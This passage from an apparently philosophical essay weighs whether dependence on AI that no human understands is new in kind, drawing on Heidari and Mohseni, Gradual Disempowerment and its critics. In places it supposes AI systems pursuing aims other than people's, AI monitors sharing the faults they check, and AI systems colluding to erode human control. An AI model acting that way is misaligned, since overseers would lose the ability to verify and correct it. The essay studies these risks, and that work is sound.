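Shared failure is not new, though. Doctors who follow the same guideline will all make its mistakes, and for 40 years everyone who relied on John Walter's proof relied on the same false step. Human checkers may not be fully independent of AI either. In a comparison covering only five subject areas, Spiro found that the models' biases varied by subject in much the same way as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned them from people. AI may make shared failures much more common, but that would be a difference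 of degree.

### Heidari and Mohseni's two differences

Heidari and Mohseni approach the question by considering an objection to their own view. The objection is that scientists are always giving up some understanding. Most physicists could not work out the theory behind their instruments themselves, and most researchers leave their statistics to software. If science has absorbed these losses, perhaps it can absorb those AI brings.

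They reply with the two differences behind their case for premise 4. First, when some people gave up understanding something, that understanding usually passed to other people, but with AI it may pass to nobody. Second, earlier tools left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole cycle of research, including the checking. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar point about the calculator, which does the arithmetic but still requires somebody to understand when arithmetic is needed and how to interpret the answer.

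The first difference is qualified with "usually" because it has exceptions. Nobody understood ether, so there was no understanding to pass on, and much of the understanding of Fogbank disappeared. But once the people who could make Fogbank had gone, the United States could not make it, which forced the agency in charge to notice what it had lost. With AI, the work can continue after the last person who understands it has left.

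Older machines also outlast the people who understand them. In the 1970s, telephone companies were still using a switchboard from 1894. But the switchboard only kept doing what it had always done, and could not have designed its replacement. An AI system that proves theorems or writes programs can keep producing new work, which other systems can check.

This suggests a sixth candidate, which does better than the other five: *wherever people relied on a continuing supply of new work, some people could do that work themselves.* The cassava cooks could carry out every step of their method, although they could not explain it. Surgeons could give ether, and the workers who made Fogbank could produce it until they retired. This matters because people who can do the work can carry on if a system fails or its owner withdraws it.

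The sixth candidate meets the first and third conditions, at least for the cases considered here, but it probably does not yet meet the second. Mathematicians can still prove theorems and engineers can still write programs. Even at Anthropic, people supervise and approve the research that Claude leads. A company may already have a program that only AI can maintain in practice, though engineers elsewhere could probably take it over with enough time. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible as a warning about whole fields than as a description of how people rely on AI now. Heidari and Mohseni's wording, that AI *can* take over the whole cycle, fits the warning better.

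Their view that understanding comes in degrees does not rule out a change in kind. A town with 20 doctors can lose them one at a time, and each departure may be much like the one before, but after the last one the town has no doctor.

### The case for a difference of degree

Those who see only a difference of degree can point out that people have always relied on minds they could not see into. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that people may relate to some opaque AI much as laypeople relate to experts. If so, the ordinary division of labour between laypeople and experts could be a model for using AI ethically. *Of opaque oracles* also supports this view, with AlphaFold2 as its example.

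Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, disagrees. Scientists rely on a thermometer because it uses a regular physical process, and on a simulation because it follows a procedure informed by theory. They rely on a colleague for reasons to do with how experts reach their judgements. Duede argues that none of these reasons carries over to deep learning, since scientists do not stand in the right relation to what happens inside the network. A good score on past data is not enough either, because cases that are rare in the test may be common in the world. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, but only by a new type of justification.

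Perhaps this kind of reliance is older than AI. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, and no colleague can tell them. They rely on trials, which may also be a poor guide to patients unlike those who took part. Duede has a good argument that a neural network is neither a thermometer nor a colleague, but neither is a drug that works for unknown reasons.

A second argument that the change is one of degree is that dependence has been growing for centuries, and institutions have grown with it. Eric Schliesser, in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, starts from Rousseau's 1755 observation that the ruler of a whole people cannot watch over it as the head of an estate can. The ruler appoints officials, cannot see everything they do, and so appoints others to monitor them. Censuses, public records, central banks and standard weights all help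 people manage what they cannot see, though each adds some obscurity of its own. Schliesser expects AI to require more institutions of this kind and to make them harder to run, because checking becomes more difficult and expensive as AI solves the easy problems. He therefore expects skilled human judgement to become more valuable.

This is a good reason to think people can manage a lot of opacity. But Schliesser's officials are people, so a parliament can summon them and successors can replace them. His argument would be weaker if AI did most of the monitoring too, since the monitors might then have the same faults they were meant to detect.

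Whole fields have also lapsed before. *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories*, a message to a mathematicians' mailing list, describes its writer's move into "a truly dead field", invariant theory. It studies quantities that stay the same when one rewrites an expression in new coordinates. A professor named Turnbull was reputedly the last invariant theorist. After Turnbull died, the writer's adviser, Gian-Carlo Rota, visited the professor's old university, where someone took him to Turnbull's office and said he could box up material from it. The field later revived.

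The history of invariant theory shows that a field can recover after its last expert dies, at least when there are books, papers and interested students. It doesn't show that people are likely to become experts in a field that never had any. Also, nobody depended on a steady supply of new theorems about invariants while the field was dead. If machines had kept producing them, mathematicians could have used them without reviving the field, and might have had less reason to revive it.

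### Understanding as a good in itself

Premise 5, that people lose something of value, does not depend on premise 4, because a loss can be serious even if similar ones have happened before. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never says why. It supplies a vaccine against a new virus, or a proof of an old conjecture. They think people should use its answers, but in a world that relied on it, nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle were gone.

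The first of their three reasons for minding is that understanding is an achievement, valuable beyond the knowledge that comes with it. Many people would agree about their own lives. Someone who has seen why there are infinitely many prime numbers would not usually swap that understanding for a certificate that the theorem is true.

But AI need not take this good away. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes about 2,300 years ago, and grasping the proof is no less of an achievement for a student today. If mathematicians come to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, the same will hold for them, even though Claude found much of the argument first. They will have missed the chance to discover it themselves, but almost everyone who understands any mathematics learned it from someone else.

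So people lose this good only where nobody learns the explanation, either because it is too hard or because nobody has the time. The woman with high blood pressure never understood her target, but she may still care that somebody understands it, as people who will never study black holes are glad that others do. It is hard to say how much this should count against her chance of avoiding a stroke, and Heidari and Mohseni do not try to measure it.

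### Finding and repairing failures

Their second reason is practical. A community that understands something can anticipate, diagnose and fix its failures. AI that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in a new area, and it may not pursue people's aims. Heidari and Mohseni say that confirming whether it does either requires a check that does not rely entirely on the AI being checked, and that for now this takes people with that understanding.

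Those people have to understand different things in different cases. For a formal proof, understanding the statement and the checker is enough. For a medical program, understanding the trial gives less protection, because a trial takes years and leaves out some kinds of patients. For a program that a company's agents changed this morning, there may be no good test yet, and the engineers may have to read the code. The practical reason is therefore strongest where tests are slow, weak or missing.

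It is also stronger for repair than for detection. NNSA's engineers could tell that the new Fogbank was bad, but they needed to know about the impurity to make it properly. An accurate test of the blood-pressure program might show that it sets bad targets for people with diabetes. Doctors could then stop using it for those patients and prevent further harm. But to give them good targets, someone would have to retrain the program or find out what it had got wrong.

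If people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims, they could leave much of the repair to AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical reason would then have less weight. A system's own assurance that it is reliable would not count as verification, and neither would another system's assurance if the two made the same mistakes.

### Self-government, and how people might lose it

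Heidari and Mohseni's third reason is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and contest what others do in their name. They imagine an AI that knows everyone's values perfectly and could choose the right research questions, and compare it to a machine that predicts an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

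The comparison shows why people should choose their own aims, but voting does not require much scientific understanding. Few voters could explain how a vaccine works. They manage because experts disagree in public, and because a patients' group or an opposition party can find an expert to argue its case. If no human could follow the subject, each side might still have an AI argue for it, but citizens would be choosing between arguments that no human could judge. People can contest a decision without understanding everything behind it, but they need someone on their side who understands enough to say what is wrong with it.

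Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose this sort of influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot mistreat everybody, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, every state could be in that position.

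Losing understanding mainly affects people's ability to steer deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues imagine markets too fast and complex for anyone to regulate sensibly, laws that citizens cannot follow without AI, and official decisions that people can review only by asking more AI. A regulator could still impose fines but would not know whom to fine or for what. Voters could still dismiss a government but could not tell whether its policies had worked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate law, institutions and science for themselves.

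But even a population that understood the economy perfectly could still have little leverage over it if the economy could run without their work. Dockworkers who don't understand a port's software can close the port by going on strike, as long as it can't run without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the loss of understanding makes a loss of power harder to notice and reverse, but it is not the main cause.

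The fullest criticism of the argument, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would still go to the people who owned the machines. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to agree on a response. The writer guesses that, if researchers had solved technical alignment, all of humanity losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The writer also argues that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad, because aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than the people it replaced, and might increase their effective control over events.

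These are good reasons to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose power, but much weaker reasons to think that self-government would survive. If a few dozen people own the machines and receive truthful advice, everyone else has still lost their say. The reply also assumes that those few can tell which assistants are truthful, and they would need an independent way to check. Heidari and Mohseni set the same condition for worrying less about failures.

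Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, form movements and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička borrows a comparison from a historian of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The objection seems right about resistance, which often requires little technical understanding. But it is harder to say what should replace a system that nobody understands, and a movement that cannot say this may struggle to get what it wants.

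A shorter objection, *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) on the blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control and expects checks and balances to last, partly because American and Chinese AI systems are unlikely to collude. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition would be enough to erode human control, even without collusion. But the question about control is fair, because no society has ever fully understood or directed its own economy. Here too, AI threatens to reduce understanding and control that were always partial.

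### If waiting costs lives

Suppose AI finds a drug that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and researchers need two years to work out why it works. If doctors waited for the explanation, 20,000 people would die. None of the three reasons for valuing understanding seems strong enough to justify waiting.

Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the drug once it had passed its trials, and researchers would explain it afterwards. This answers the simplest form of the objection, because people can usually have the cure first and understand it later. Heidari and Mohseni add that people are less able to foresee or correct the consequences of using something nobody understands. In the extreme, they say, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems that people rely on. That is a strong reason to understand power grids and the AI systems themselves, but a weaker reason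 to understand every drug.

They also admit that some of the loss remains. A laboratory explaining a drug that already works is not looking for a new one. If 20 laboratories spent a year on explanations, and each would otherwise have found a drug that saves 50 people a year, 1,000 lives would be lost for every year those drugs were delayed. Some explanations would save lives in return, by showing which patients a drug will harm or how to make a better one. For those that would not, Heidari and Mohseni say only that their three reasons justify the loss, and they offer no way to decide how much loss is too much.

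Their rules could also slow the research. Outside emergencies, scientists could hand a task to AI only if the scientific community could still understand and defend the results and keep the skills to do the work. Junior researchers would also have to carry out their methods without AI until they were competent. These are sensible ways to keep a field alive, but someone with a fatal illness might prefer faster research. The emergency exception requires exceptional stakes and a democratic decision. A disease that kills 500 people a year would probably not qualify, but a hundred such diseases kill 50,000. If the exception covered them all, it would apply to a large part of medicine.

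A society might decide, after a proper debate, that it wants cures as fast as possible, even if it understands fewer of them. Heidari and Mohseni's third reason gives some support to respecting that choice, since it would be an exercise of self-government. But the choice could be hard to reverse. If people changed their minds 30 years later, they would need teachers who could still do the research themselves, and there might be very few left.
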